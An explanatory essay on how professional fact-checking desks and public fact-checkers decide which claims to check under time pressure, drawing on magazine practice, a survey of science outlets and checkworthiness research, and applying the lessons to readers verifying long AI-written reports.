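# How professional fact-checking desks allocate scrutiny, and what that means for checking long AI outputs

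## Two kinds of fact-checking and the problem of limited time

Fact-checking means comparing the statements in a piece of non-fiction with the evidence for them. American magazines have paid people to do it since the 1920s. Now people who never trained for it have to do it too. An analyst or a civil servant asks an AI system for a report, soon receives several thousand words with citations, and has to decide whether to rely on them. Suppose the report contains two hundred statements that could be wrong and the reader has two hours. Splitting the time evenly gives each statement thirty-six seconds, enough to open a cited page but rarely enough to read it.

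Two hundred statements is an ordinary number for a report of about four thousand words, judging by the memos in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI systems write 1,440 investment memos of 900 to 1,200 words, each with a short table of figures, and used software to split the memos into separate statements. The average ranged from 48 statements per memo for one system to 63 for another. Financial writing contains many figures, so a report on another subject may have fewer statements per page, but research reports also tend to be longer than memos. When Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, tried to verify AI-written research reports on technical questions, they found hundreds of checkable statements in a single report, and a hard one could take hours to check. They concluded that nobody could check such reports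 exhaustively at any scale.

### What counts as a claim

These counts measure claims. A claim is a single statement that can be true or false and that a person can check on its own. Most sentences in a report contain several. For example, an invented report on a supermarket chain might say, "Sales rose 8 percent in 2025, the fastest growth of any regional chain, because the company closed its weakest stores." A checker would split that sentence roughly as follows.

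- The company's sales rose by 8 percent in 2025.
- No other regional chain grew faster that year.
- The company closed some stores.
- Those stores were its weakest.
- The closures caused the rise in sales.

A checker can confirm the 8 percent in the annual report in a minute. The ranking takes much longer, since the checker needs the same figure for every competitor and has to decide which chains count as regional. There may be no document that settles the causal claim, in which case the checker can only find out who offers that explanation and on what grounds. The software built by Luo and colleagues also handles each type of claim differently. It looks up reported values in official filings, recalculates changes, and searches the source text for causal statements. The thirty-six seconds is therefore an average over claims that need very different amounts of time.

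Splitting a sentence into claims has no natural stopping point. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) take the statement that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban. It can be split into one claim for each state, and then further, down to "California exists." Splitting can also remove context that a claim needs. In another of their examples, John Smith, a guest on a podcast about electric vehicles, defends government regulation. A checker who receives only "John Smith supports government regulations" may find that Smith opposes regulation in some other field and mark a correct sentence as false.

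People do not reliably agree on which sentences contain a claim. Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators sort 6,490 sentences from AI answers into those with a factual claim and those without. The annotators' agreement was 0.44 in the first practice round and 0.72 in the final one, after they had discussed their disagreements, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Any count of the claims in a document, or of the share that are wrong, therefore depends partly on who split the text into claims and what rule they used.

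A checker must also choose whether to test that the cited source backs a claim or that the claim is true. An unsupported claim, one that its cited source or any available source does not back, may still be true. Huang and colleagues point out that a claim can also agree with its citation while the cited work is outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. Looking up the citation takes much less work than establishing the truth, and a reader in a hurry will usually settle for it.

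### Editorial and public fact-checking

Journalists use the word "fact-checking" for two different jobs. Editorial fact-checking means verifying a publication's own text to remove errors before it appears. Public fact-checking means choosing and assessing claims that other people have already put into circulation. Organisations such as PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and Snopes do this, and many journalists call it political fact-checking because politicians supply much of the material. In *Here's How the First Fact-Checkers Were Able to Do Their Jobs* (Fabry, 2017), Lucas Graves, who wrote a book on public fact-checkers, says their mission separates them from magazine checkers.

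The two jobs also ration time differently. An editorial checker works on one finite text. The magazine will put its name to all of it, so every claim is in scope and the checker has to decide how hard to check each one. A public fact-checker faces an open-ended supply of claims. *Fact-checking what matters* (2026), a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, puts that supply at hundreds of thousands of false claims a day, online and offline. No desk can check more than a small fraction of them, so choosing which claims to check matters more than deciding how thoroughly to check them.

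The reader of a long AI report has a fixed text to check, as a magazine checker does, and may base a decision on any part of it. But the reader has far too little time to check it all and has to leave most claims unchecked, as a public fact-checker does. Experience from both trades is therefore relevant, though neither developed its methods for this case.

Editorial checking has two main forms, which *The Science Journalism Handbook* (Borel, 2021) calls the magazine model and the newspaper model. In the magazine model, someone other than the writer and editor goes through the nearly finished piece line by line and tests each claim against its source. The checker also asks whether the evidence supports the larger argument, since a story can be wrong even if each fact in it is right. The newspaper model has no separate checker. Writers verify their own work, and editors question whatever looks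 doubtful to them. In *The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism* (Borel, Sheikh et al., 2018), several editors describe this as a "sniff test" or a "gut check". Many publications now use a separate checker for long or legally risky stories and the newspaper model for the rest.

The separate job of fact-checker dates from the 1920s. In 1923, *Time* began employing people specifically to check articles before publication. Its first checker, Nancy Ford, had joined as a secretarial assistant who clipped newspapers for the writers. *The New Yorker* took up rigorous checking in 1927, after it ran a profile of the poet Edna St. Vincent Millay so full of errors that her mother threatened to sue for libel, according to *The Rise and Fall of Facts* (2019). The best-known earlier newspaper effort to improve accuracy, the New York *World*'s Bureau of Accuracy and Fair Play, dealt mostly with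 fakery and complaints after publication.

The magazine model is not universal, mainly because it is slow and expensive. Only 34 percent of the science outlets surveyed by Borel and colleagues used designated fact-checkers. *Discover* magazine allowed its checkers up to 25 hours for a feature of 3,100 words, or about 125 words an hour. At that pace, a reader with two hours could check the first page of an AI report.

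### Three ways to spend the time

Financial auditors have long faced the same problem with ledgers. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of listed companies. Its standard *AS 1105* allows an auditor to examine every item in an account, select specific items, or draw a sample. A reader checking a report on a deadline has much the same options.

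The reader can check every claim lightly. Half a minute per claim is enough to see whether the link opens, whether the number appears on the cited page and whether the name is spelled correctly. This should catch a dead link or a wrong digit, but it will seldom catch a source that supports a weaker statement than the one in the report, because that requires reading the source. Finding every claim is also harder than it sounds. In her handbook chapter, Borel has editors underline each fact in a six-paragraph passage and compare the result with her answer sheet, and she expects them to have missed a few.

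Fabry describes a 1927 memo from *Time*'s co-founder Briton Hadden, under which the checker put a coloured dot over every word: red if she had confirmed it in an authoritative source such as a reference book, black if she had found it in a newspaper, and green if nobody could check it or she had accepted it on the author's word. The page went to press with all three colours on it. A light check of an AI report leaves a similar mixture, but the reader normally keeps no record of which claims could not be checked or were taken on trust.

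The alternative is triage, which means deciding which claims to check first, or at all, when time is short. The reader estimates how likely each claim is to be wrong and how much damage it would do if it were, then spends, say, ten minutes on each of the top dozen. Decisive claims, those on which the report's conclusion or the reader's own decision depends, come first. Auditors do something similar when they pick out entries that are unusually large, suspicious or of a kind that has gone wrong before. Huang and colleagues also used triage after giving up on exhaustive checking, drawing 40 claims from each report and favouring important and error-prone ones.

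Triage puts the effort where a mistake would do harm, but *AS 1105* states that results from items an auditor has picked for a reason "cannot be projected to the entire population." If the top twelve claims in a 200-claim report hold up, the reader still has no measured basis for judging the other 188. The ranking is also a guess, and a reader who checks only the surprising claims will miss an error in a dull one.

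A random audit answers that objection. The reader numbers the claims and checks a random sample, so the results can be used to estimate how many of the unchecked claims are wrong. But random selection ignores how important each claim is, and much of a sample of twelve may be background that no decision depends on. If exactly one of the two hundred claims is wrong, and it is the decisive one, the sample has a 6 percent chance of including it.

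A reader can combine these approaches, as auditors routinely do. How much doubt to accept is a separate question. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the companion standard on sampling, it depends on the cost and time of examining everything and on the consequences of being wrong. By that reasoning, the same report might deserve ten minutes of checking from a curious reader and several days from someone about to use it to move a pension fund.

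### When the author is a model

Magazine-style checking has always depended on writing taking much longer than checking. A writer and an editor may spend weeks or months on a feature, so another 25 hours of checking is tolerable. With a model, checking takes longer than writing. Generating another thousand words takes almost no effort, but at the density of the investment memos, they add around fifty claims. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) starts from the premise that output grows far more easily than the capacity to verify it, so a reviewer may have to approve a document after seeing a small fraction of its claims. Length used to be weak evidence of the effort behind a document, but now it is hardly evidence at all.

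The other difference is the record of research behind the text. A magazine writer gives the checker an annotated draft with a source for every fact, along with interview recordings, transcripts and phone numbers, and the checker can call the writer to ask where a sentence came from. A model has no reporting notes to hand over. It supplies citations, and some systems also log their searches and intermediate steps, but these logs can leave much of a report unaccounted for. *MiroEval* (2026), a test of 13 AI research systems, used automated judges to compare finished reports with such logs. Most of what the systems found reached their reports, with a best score of 87.0. When the judges tried to trace the contents of the reports back to the logged research, the best system scored 63.3 and most of the others scored below 55. The evaluation could not determine whether the untraceable material came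 from unrecorded reasoning or was invented.

The missing notebook matters less when an AI report cites public documents, because readers can open them directly, which no one outside a magazine can do with a confidential interview. The problem is claims that have no citation, or whose cited source doesn't contain them. A human writer can usually explain how such a claim got there. A model will also give an explanation if asked, but that explanation is more generated text that needs checking.

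Luo and colleagues phrase the reader's concern as "does this memo contain a statement I should not rely on?" Nobody can answer that by properly checking two hundred claims in two hours. The evidence has to show which claims a reader with so little time should check and how long to spend on each, whether the habits that desks developed for checking human writers also catch the errors that models make, and how much a reader who finds no errors can conclude about the claims left unchecked.

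## What desks say they do: guidelines, first-hand accounts and a survey

The rule at the best-known magazine desks is to check everything, but no desk can check every fact equally hard. At *The New Yorker*, the rule covers even the poems, the cartoons and the table of contents, according to *Fact-Checking at The New Yorker*, a 2002 lecture by Canby, the head of the magazine's checking department. Checkers at *The Atlantic* verify every fact it prints, and those at the German news weekly *Der Spiegel* underline every verifiable piece of information in a manuscript. Desks ration scrutiny through choices that checkers tend to mention only in passing: who gets the piece, whom to phone first, which passages need a third look, and what can wait when the deadline is close.

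### Taking a piece apart at *The New Yorker*

A *New Yorker* checker starts with the writer, who explains how the piece came together and hands over the material behind it. The checker then goes through the proof and underlines every fact. *How fact-checking and reporting mix* (Williams, 2020) presents a panel of four current and former checkers from the magazine. One of them, Alexandra Schwartz, says that much of the piece ends up underlined, and that the checker strikes out each item with a squiggly line after confirming it.

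Fergus McIntosh, then the most senior checker under Canby, told the panel that he tends to start by identifying everyone in the piece. Some are public figures with press officers, while others may be travelling or may never have dealt with a journalist. He didn't explain why he starts with people, but the likely reason is that a source may take a week to return a call, whereas a checker can look up a date any time before the deadline. If so, checkers order their work partly by how long answers take to arrive, and the first claim they pursue may not be the most important.

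Canby's staff try to reach everyone a story mentions, quoted or not, he explained in *The New Yorker’s chief fact-checker on how to get things right* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2017). They give people the substance of their quotations but never read the quotations aloud, because people who hear their own words tend to want to change them. The calls serve partly to verify and partly to warn. Canby compares the process to "a series of controlled explosions", because he thinks it is better for angry subjects to object before publication than after. Someone reading an AI report for their own use has nobody to warn, so the time a magazine spends on a story is a somewhat high estimate of what verification alone would take.

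The magazine began to require writers' notes, tapes and transcripts in the mid-1990s, after a long libel case over quotations in a profile by Janet Malcolm. Until then, writers had supplied books, clippings and phone numbers. Checkers now normally read the notes and also call the source, because notes can be wrong. A reporter writing by hand condenses what someone said, and may write down the best remark afterwards in the car. The notes also show where vivid passages came from. Jonathan Blitzer, another former checker on the panel, was shocked to find that writers had assembled some of his favourite scenes from things like a YouTube clip, part of an interview and a photograph of the street.

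Once the names and dates are right, the checker asks whether the writer understood the sources. If John McPhee has relied on a geological survey report, a checker makes sure he read it correctly. In the 1990s, checkers also took on questions of logic, fairness and balance, though nobody planned it. Under the editor Tina Brown, drafts of 8,000 to 12,000 words began to arrive on a Thursday for an issue that closed the following Wednesday. The editors were too busy to stand back from the stories, and when a problem arose they asked the checkers why nobody had warned them. By 2017 Canby regarded what he called "fact-based opinions" as the more complex part of the job. His checkers speak up when an argument has an egregious gap, which can be missed by checking each claim separately.

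Some statements have almost no outside evidence. McIntosh singles out people's thoughts as needing great care. When Jiayang Fan, a checker who became a staff writer, wrote that a sense of malaise had come over her during an interview, her checker asked whether she had documentation.

All this takes a lot of work. For a 17,000-word article about an Iraqi SWAT team fighting to retake Mosul, two checkers set out to call the 42 people in it, some of whom answered from combat and asked them to ring back later. Two checkers also worked on a 30,000-word article about the Church of Scientology, which is known for suing. One of them spent six months on it and compiled 938 questions for the church, about one for every 32 words of the article. The church's representatives answered many of them with just "right" or "wrong", which Canby found of little use, but over a day of talks they revealed enough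 to lead the checkers to new sources.

Every article at the magazine had a checker, but the editors also had firm ideas about who should handle the ones where a mistake would do the most harm. In RealClearBooks' *When Fact-Checking Meant Something* (2025), Susan Choi, who checked there in the mid-1990s, recalls that she got the easier material and was not the first choice for a piece that might bring a lawsuit, cause an international incident or ruin somebody.

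A writer's reputation, however, did not exempt their work from checking. Canby and a colleague spent two months checking excerpts from *A Bright Shining Lie*, Neil Sheehan's book about the Vietnam War. They travelled to Sheehan's home near Washington, because his sources filled twenty-five filing cabinets there, and found nothing to change. Canby told his audience that the department would be a "complete waste of time" if every writer were like Sheehan. But the magazine could not have known the excerpts were accurate without checking them, and one writer's accuracy was little evidence that the next writer would be accurate too.

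### Asking the author at *The Atlantic*

*The Atlantic*'s routine resembles *The New Yorker*'s, with an early question that serves as triage. In *Word by Word, Line by Line*, an email to the magazine's subscribers, Rolzhausen (2023) explains how she checked part of "What ISIS Really Wants", Graeme Wood's 2015 feature about the ideology of the Islamic State. She first reads a piece several times and learns about its subject. The author then annotates the draft with sources or talks her through it, and tells her which people may be difficult or sensitive to deal with. She then asks what the author is most worried about, which she calls the most important question.

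Once she has the answer, she underlines every fact in red pencil and marks the legally risky sections with circled stars to show they need checking three times. She scripts what she has to confirm with a difficult source, because those conversations are "too important to leave anything to chance". She interviews the author's sources, reviews their quotations, calls a few outside experts and takes the results back to the author. She tries to propose new wording for each problem. If she can't think of an easy fix, she often takes this to mean she hasn't understood the problem yet and keeps researching.

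Asking authors what worries them takes a minute and draws on knowledge that isn't in the draft, such as which source hesitated, which figure came second-hand, and where they pushed a sentence a little further than the evidence. But it can't expose a mistake that the author sincerely believes. Rolzhausen's example shows why the rest of the procedure exists. Wood had attributed one view to friends of Musa Cerantonio, an Australian who guided foreigners to the Islamic State. Cerantonio told Rolzhausen that the person was someone he knew from chat rooms, not a friend. Wood realised who it was, and they changed the line to describe a Western convert within the group. Two other people who knew the movement then thought a passage about leaders who failed to declare a caliphate was too strong. Cerantonio had made the statement to Wood, so a perfect transcript of their interview would have supported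 the stronger wording, but he moderated it when Rolzhausen asked him directly.

Rolzhausen does not report how often authors' worries turn out to be justified. Schwartz's related rule of thumb from *The New Yorker* is that the writers who treat a checker's questions as aggression are the ones who make mistakes. This is an impression from one desk, but it would be a useful warning sign if it held generally.

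A reader can also ask an AI system Rolzhausen's question. The answer is useful only if the model flags the passages most likely to be wrong.

### *Der Spiegel*'s written rules

The fullest written rules come from *Der Spiegel* in Hamburg. In *Organizing the newsroom for better and accurate investigative reporting*, Janssen describes the magazine's documentation department, which he headed. It employed roughly 70 "documentation journalists" on desks that matched the magazine's sections. They included physicists, lawyers, economists, historians and scholars of Islam, and often had doctorates.

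The checkers also help with research before an article is written. Axel Pult, the department's deputy head, told the Columbia Journalism Review that, to oversimplify, they were researchers from Monday to Wednesday and checkers on Thursday and Friday. He saw no conflict of interest as long as nobody checked their own writing, and thought it helped that they had chosen some of the sources without time pressure. That is reasonable up to a point, but checkers are poorly placed to doubt sources they supplied themselves.

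Checkers use standard signs to mark each statement as correct, incorrect or unverifiable, and they give a source for every factual correction and quotation. If the author rejects a correction, it stays on the manuscript, marked "n.ü." for "not accepted". The author must also be told about every contradiction and every fact the checker could not verify. Like the coloured dots at *Time*, the marks record what was still unresolved when the page went to press.

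Where possible, checkers use sources other than the author's, preferably more accurate ones. Maximilian Schaefer, who checked science and technology stories, said his desk uses the original scientific papers rather than newspaper reports of them. Borel and colleagues, whose survey of science outlets covers a much wider range of desks, were given a reason for this by Katie Palmer, then a senior editor at *WIRED*: "It's so easy to find anything to support any conclusion." A reader who checks an AI report only by clicking through its links has the same problem.

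At *Der Spiegel*, the desk that specialises in the subject gives complex passages a second check. After the author has entered the corrections, the checker goes over them again, along with anything else that has changed. Late changes are risky. In the Knight Science Journalism Program's *KSJ Science Editing Handbook* (2020), which contains Borel's chapter on checking, the climate reporter Kendra Pierre-Louis recalls editors who published without giving her a final look, and errors she discovered too late. Someone who asks a model to fix one paragraph runs a similar risk if it also rewrites paragraphs they had already checked.

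*Der Spiegel*'s guidelines allow for shortage of time from the outset. Checkers test each fact, by itself and in context, as far as the time and resources allow. When they have to set priorities, they start with facts that are clearly the checker's responsibility, and in particular ask:

- whether the times and dates are right;
- whether the text contradicts itself;
- whether people's names and the posts they hold are right;
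- whether the quotations are right, both in their wording and in their context;
- whether the sources are up to date and trustworthy.

Janssen calls these the most critical elements to verify when time is limited. Most of them are also the quickest to check. A date or a job title has one right answer, which a checker can often find in a minute, and a checker can spot a contradiction inside the text without an outside source. Quotations and the quality of sources can take longer. Statistics, causal explanations and the article's main argument are not on the list.

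A checker short of time who applied the list to the invented sentence about the supermarket chain's sales would confirm the year and look at where the 8 percent came from. The checker would leave the ranking against other chains and the explanation by store closures for later, although an investor would care about them far more. Medical writing has the same problem. Columbia Journalism Review's *New study gives State of the Union on science fact-checking* (2018) gives the example of a treatment that cuts the risk of a disease by 50 percent, which may mean that one patient in a hundred falls ill instead of two. A story can get the 50 percent and every name, date and quotation right and still mislead readers about how much the treatment helps.

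The list makes more sense in the context of a magazine. The phrase about the checker's clear responsibility implies that the writer and editor have already argued over the thesis, and that the checker handles the details they tend to overlook by then. Small errors are also the ones readers notice, and Fan warned her audience that a misspelled name makes readers doubt the rest of the piece. With only twenty minutes left, a checker can settle a dozen names and dates or get halfway through one hard question. The list is less useful for an AI report that no editor has challenged, because a reader who follows it may correct a dozen details and still act on a wrong conclusion.

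Borel's advice to editors with little money runs almost the other way. She puts potential liabilities first, above all any accusation of a crime or other misdeed. She also asks for strong evidence behind a set of "big claims", wherever they appear:

- sweeping statements about what scientists say;
- findings that go against most of the existing studies;
- suggestions that somebody committed a crime or an ethical breach;
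- information about medical devices, diets or other products that could harm a reader if it is wrong.

Borel puts spellings, places, dates and confusions between millions and billions on a separate checklist, which the writer runs through for every story because these facts are easy to confirm and easy to get wrong. The writer, who already has the sources open, handles these routine details so that the editor can concentrate on claims that could do damage. Her list favours facts where an error would do serious harm, whereas *Der Spiegel*'s mostly favours facts that a checker can settle quickly. Hers is the better starting point for someone with a decision to make, although it was shaped by concern about lawsuits and readers' health, and a report's decisive claim may involve neither.

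In its 1949 guidelines, *Der Spiegel* also advised journalists to leave out information when in doubt. This takes almost no time, and a reader of an AI report can do the same with any doubtful claim that they don't need for their decision.

### What ordinary desks do

*The New Yorker*, *The Atlantic* and *Der Spiegel* are unusually well staffed. The survey by Borel and colleagues gives a better idea of other publications, at least in science journalism. It grew out of a workshop in Palo Alto in October 2017, where Deborah Blum, who directs the Knight Science Journalism Program at MIT, asked 25 science editors how many worked regularly with fact-checkers. About six raised a hand. Blum found no data on whether that was typical, so she hired Borel to collect some.

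Borel and colleagues compiled a list of 247 outlets, most of them American, and emailed each a questionnaire. Editors at 79 outlets, just under a third, sent complete answers. The team also surveyed 165 journalists, 35 fact-checkers and 22 journalism programmes, and conducted 91 interviews. They recruited the journalists and fact-checkers through social media and personal networks, so those groups are not a representative sample. Editors who care about checking may also have been more likely to respond, which would make the industry's checking look better than it is.

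The editors gave the following answers when asked who is responsible for fact-checking.

| Who does the checking | Share of outlets |
|---|---|
| Designated fact-checkers or researchers | 34% |
| Authors | 20% |
| Editors | 18% |
| Copy editors | 15% |
| Authors and editors together | 9% |
| Other | 4% |

The relevant rows of the survey add up to 47 percent of outlets leaving fact-checking to the people who wrote and edited the story. Outlets with large audiences generally relied on the writer. Yet about two-thirds of outlets, both print and online, said they had formal fact-checking. Many editors must therefore use that phrase for something less than an independent check, so readers learn little from a publication's statement that it fact-checks its stories unless it also says who does the checking.

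Checking differed mainly between news and long features, and hardly at all between print and digital outlets. Many outlets published both news and features, and *Quanta*, *Undark*, *Hakai* and NPR, among others, used a separate checker for only some stories. Borel's handbook chapter reserves the full check for long features with many interviews, narrative podcast series, packages of related pieces, and stories of any length that accuse a scientist of fraud, misconduct or a conflict of interest. It exempts quick explainers and short reports on new studies.

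A "hot tip from a solid source" also goes in the lighter group. This is odd, because elsewhere in the chapter Borel warns editors about important claims that rest on a single person or paper, as tips often do. The placement seems to reflect the speed of news more than a judgement that tips are usually right.

Some desks consider the author as well as the story. *Undark* looks at how experienced a writer is and whether its editors have worked with them before. *Aeon*, which publishes mostly experts, gives their essays a shorter check. *FiveThirtyEight* had copy editors check basic facts and called in a quantitative editor when a piece involved research findings or a large dataset. Stories aggregated from other publications got the least attention. About half of the outlets that ran them did not check them at all, and another 19 percent checked only basics such as names and dates.

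By most of these standards, a long AI report needs the fuller check, because it is long, often complex, and written by an author whose record on the subject the reader usually doesn't know. Much of it also restates what other people have published, as aggregated stories do. Editors who skip the check on aggregated stories presumably trust the original outlet to have done it, but the outlet's check wouldn't catch a mistake made in the retelling.

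Grading by story type determines how much checking a document gets but gives little guidance on where in the document to focus. The few time budgets in the survey suggest that even short items take hours to check. *Discover* allowed up to 25 hours for a long feature and three to four hours for a 235-word item. The short item's pace, about 60 to 80 words an hour, is slower than the feature's. A plausible explanation is that the checker has to learn the subject either way, and in a feature that work helps with more sentences. *bioGraphic* suggested eight to twelve hours for a story.

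### Written rules and working practice

Written guidelines only partly show what happens at a desk. Only 39 percent of the outlets in the survey gave their checkers written guidelines, while 83 percent of the checkers had received some. Borel and colleagues suspect that the checkers they reached happened to work for better-organised outlets. One editor avoided written guidelines partly on legal advice, because a lawsuit may be harder to defend if a publication has broken its own rules. A desk may therefore be careful even if it has no written guidelines. The same legal risk gives desks that do have them a reason to keep them vague.

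The expertise and hours behind the rules vary too. *Der Spiegel* had a former doctor checking its medical stories. In the survey, 87 percent of the checkers had no science degree, and 58 percent of outlets did not require a background in science or science journalism. In Nieman Storyboard's *How to work with fact checkers* (2025), a former intern at *Shape* magazine recalls checking freelancers' articles during an unpaid summer internship. One freelance checker told the survey team that at least two of her clients capped the hours for each story. If a piece turned out harder than expected, she could work for less money or check less thoroughly, under the same instructions in both cases.

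The first-hand accounts are biased toward memorable cases, because Canby was addressing journalism students and Rolzhausen was writing to paying subscribers. They describe six months on Scientology and hours with an Islamic State recruiter, but say much less about ordinary articles. The accounts are good evidence that these methods exist and that experienced people believe in them.

There is much less evidence that the methods reduce errors. The survey asked who checks and how, but did not count the mistakes left in the stories. Canby called mistakes "inevitable and constant", and McIntosh (2025), in *Trust is a fragile plant*, takes how upset *New Yorker* subscribers are when checking fails as a sign that they trust the process. Desks learn about some mistakes from readers, but complaints reveal only the errors that somebody noticed and reported. A few outlets track their corrections, including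 NPR and *Slate*, which keep public lists, but those lists have the same gap. *Der Spiegel*'s department once made 1,153 corrections in a single issue, yet the magazine published invented stories by its reporter Claas Relotius for years.

Editors in the survey disagreed about whether a separate checker is necessary. Supporters pointed to the mistakes checkers catch even in the work of veteran writers. Several others thought well-trained reporters and editors should manage without one. Nobody had compared similar stories with and without a checker, so neither side could show how many errors a checker removes. One editor had tried to hire a full-time checker, and everyone on the site agreed that the quality would improve greatly. But the company wanted to know how the position would make money, and the editor conceded that better quality was "hard to quantify and hard to justify financially."

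## How fact-checkers choose among claims: interviews and content analysis

Researchers have studied how public fact-checkers choose the few claims they can take up by interviewing them, watching them choose with sliders on a screen, and analyzing what they published. Fact-checkers in very different countries name much the same criteria: the harm a claim could do, how far it will spread, and whether anyone can check it. They disagree more about which criterion should take priority.

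### Harm and the FABLE questionnaire

Sehat, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation as a Harm*, interviewed 23 fact-checkers in 15 countries for about an hour each. All 23 said they would prioritise a claim that could lead to physical harm. They mostly meant rumours that provoke violence against a group and health claims that discourage people from, for example, getting vaccinated. Damage to society, such as from false claims about an election, came second, and some interviewees said it was urgent because it could lead to physical harm. One mentioned the deaths connected with the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

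The answers are plausible, but the interviewers had expected harm to be a main factor and asked about it directly. They also did much of their recruiting in September 2021, when vaccine rumours took up a lot of fact-checkers' time.

One interviewee in South Africa said he considers how many people are likely to act on a claim and how badly each would be hurt, so a small harm can matter a great deal if the claim is widespread. Few of the others described any systematic method. Teams tended to decide case by case, in a meeting or chat group, or by asking someone senior.

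Harm also competes with more ordinary pressures. Some organisations earn money from social media platforms for each check they complete, which rewards quick checks. Editors like claims that are already front-page news because they bring in readers. When a claim looks as if it will take too long, checkers tend to do easier ones first, so a dangerous claim can wait behind several harmless ones.

Sehat and colleagues wrote a questionnaire to make the choice less improvised, drawing on the interviews, earlier research and workshops with experts. They named it FABLE, after its five dimensions.

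- Fragmentation is the slow damage a claim does to trust between people or in institutions. A doctored photograph of Mike Tyson in an anti-vaccination T-shirt may look like a joke, but it adds to a story that many people have already heard.
- Actionability is how directly a claim prompts somebody to do harm. A post that accuses a man of kidnapping children and gives his address would rank high.
- Believability depends on the audience. When a new strain of COVID-19 appears, an expert may see at once that a message about it is nonsense, but most people know little about the strain and may find nothing reliable to read.
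- Likelihood of spread covers the reach and record of whoever is passing the claim on. An influencer who has spread rumours before is a worse sign than an unknown account.
- Exploitativeness is the use of people's fears or weaknesses, as when a financial scam targets the elderly.

FABLE does not produce a single score, so each desk decides how to weigh different harms. The team compares a widely shared post saying that women who take a COVID-19 vaccine cannot get pregnant with a post in which a political candidate accuses a rival of sexual assault. Neither post calls for action, and both are likely to spread. The vaccine post may be more believable, but the accusation may do more damage to trust in the election. A desk's choice of which to check first depends on how it weighs a risk to many women's health against harm to one person's reputation and to the democratic process.

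Four experts tried FABLE, and all thought it could be useful. One said his organisation already used an "informal, unwritten version" of it, and another warned against adding the dimensions together. Their approval doesn't show that a desk using FABLE would pick better claims. Answering the questions is also slow at first, which is a drawback for people who are short of time.

### What a claim needs before harm counts

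Fact-checkers rule out many claims before assessing their harm. In *The truth game*, Cazzamatta (2025) drew on 40 interviews with fact-checkers and 3,154 articles published in 2022 by more than 20 organisations in eight countries. She identified three conditions a claim must meet first. It must be checkable, which rules out opinions and predictions. It must be verifiable, meaning the desk can get the evidence and has the resources to use it. And it must already be viral enough that a fact-check won't simply give it a larger audience.

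Checkability and verifiability are easy to confuse. "A lot of people think guns should be banned" isn't checkable until somebody says how many people count as a lot. A claim about a company's conduct may be checkable, but a small desk may be unable to verify it if the company won't reply. An editor at a small Ukrainian organisation told Sehat and colleagues that this had happened to her.

Once a claim met these conditions, the weight given to other factors varied with the type of organisation. Independent fact-checkers and desks at established media placed more emphasis on prominent speakers than the global news agencies did. Independent organisations particularly valued requests from readers, while established media and the agencies gave more priority to timeliness. Cazzamatta describes the associations as moderate. Published articles leave out the claims that a desk considered and rejected,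 which limits what counting factors in them can show. If most published checks concern viral claims, desks may prefer those claims or may mostly come across viral ones.

*What makes a claim checkworthy?* (2025), a study of German and Austrian fact-checkers, suggests that reach also has an advantage over other criteria because it can be measured. The study combines interviews with ten fact-checkers and an analysis of 9,189 claims that published checks linked to. Likes and shares clearly affected whether a desk took up a claim. Relevance mattered too, but teams had no metric for it and discussed it in meetings. Fact-checkers often took up material from alternative media only if it had also appeared on social media, where they could estimate its audience.

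In *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness*, Liu, Gwizdka and Lease (2024) compared how people say they choose claims with how they actually choose them, since the two don't always match. They recruited 14 working fact-checkers and two researchers from fact-checking organisations, and first asked them to rate the importance of four qualities in a claim. The participants then searched a collection of tweets about COVID-19, using a prototype that ranked the tweets on all four qualities at once. They could adjust the weight of each quality with a slider from 0 to 1.

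| Quality of the claim | Average rating (1 to 5) | Average slider weight (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Likely harmful | 4.81 | 0.62 |
| Likely false | 4.63 | 0.73 |
| Of interest to the public | 4.50 | 0.39 |
| Verifiable | 4.44 | 0.77 |

Participants clearly gave public interest much less weight than the other qualities, though they had rated it almost as highly. Verifiability had the lowest rating and the highest weight, but the differences between the ratings, and most of those between the weights, were small enough to be chance. The sliders are also an imperfect measure. The software behind them judged each quality correctly only about 70 to 75 percent of the time, so a participant might have turned a slider down because it brought up poor results.

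Liu and colleagues inferred a three-level order of priorities from the participants' slider movements and explanations. A fact-checker starts with a quality that a claim must have, then weighs others that depend on the situation, and considers the rest if there is time. Eight of the 16 participants followed this pattern fully, six followed it in part, and two showed no such order. The team thinks Sehat and colleagues missed this order because they relied on what fact-checkers told them. That may be right, although giving people four labelled sliders could also encourage them to rank their priorities.

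The participants disagreed most about verifiability. Six of them looked for verifiable claims first, and one called this "non-negotiable". Three fact-checkers from India put harm first. One of them kept the sliders for harm and public interest at or near their maximum for most claims, and used the verifiability slider only once. Another said that if a claim was really harmful, the desk would try to balance it with other relevant opinions even when it couldn't fact-check it directly. A desk that starts with verifiability would screen out such a claim. Liu and colleagues connect putting harm first with a wider sense of social responsibility, which includes preventing violence.

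Participants also found it harder to spot claims that were likely to be false (rated 3.69 out of 5 for ease) than claims that were likely to be harmful (4.31). Even professionals seem more confident about how much harm an error would do than about where the errors are.

### Falsehoods that do no harm

The British charity Full Fact (2025) begins its public explanation of how it chooses claims with prominence. An incorrect claim by the prime minister on national radio usually takes precedence over one by a councillor on local radio. The team is also more likely to check a claim that people keep repeating. It has seen the number of cases on National Health Service waiting lists confused with the number of patients well over 50 times, and another correction takes little work because the research already exists. The team, which calls the process "not an exact science", also considers harm, how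 wrong the claim is, and whether it can get a correction.

Peter Cunliffe-Jones, a researcher at the University of Westminster, has tried to make judgements of harm more precise. He examined 250 claims that fact-checkers had already found inaccurate or misleading, and compared those that had contributed to real harm with similar ones that had not. The model he describes in *Fact-checking what matters* counts only harm that others can verify, such as damage to health, violence, distorted public policy or business losses, and not merely a false belief or a passing emotion. It also requires evidence that claims of the same kind have caused such harm before. This requirement makes the model cautious, but fact-checkers who use it could miss a new kind of harm.

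A fact-checker using the model first asks whether believing the claim would leave people with a substantively false picture. A report of an air crash may name the wrong type of plane and still tell readers correctly that a plane crashed, why, and how many people died. Under the model, that error counts as harmless, whereas naming the wrong winner of an election changes the whole picture.

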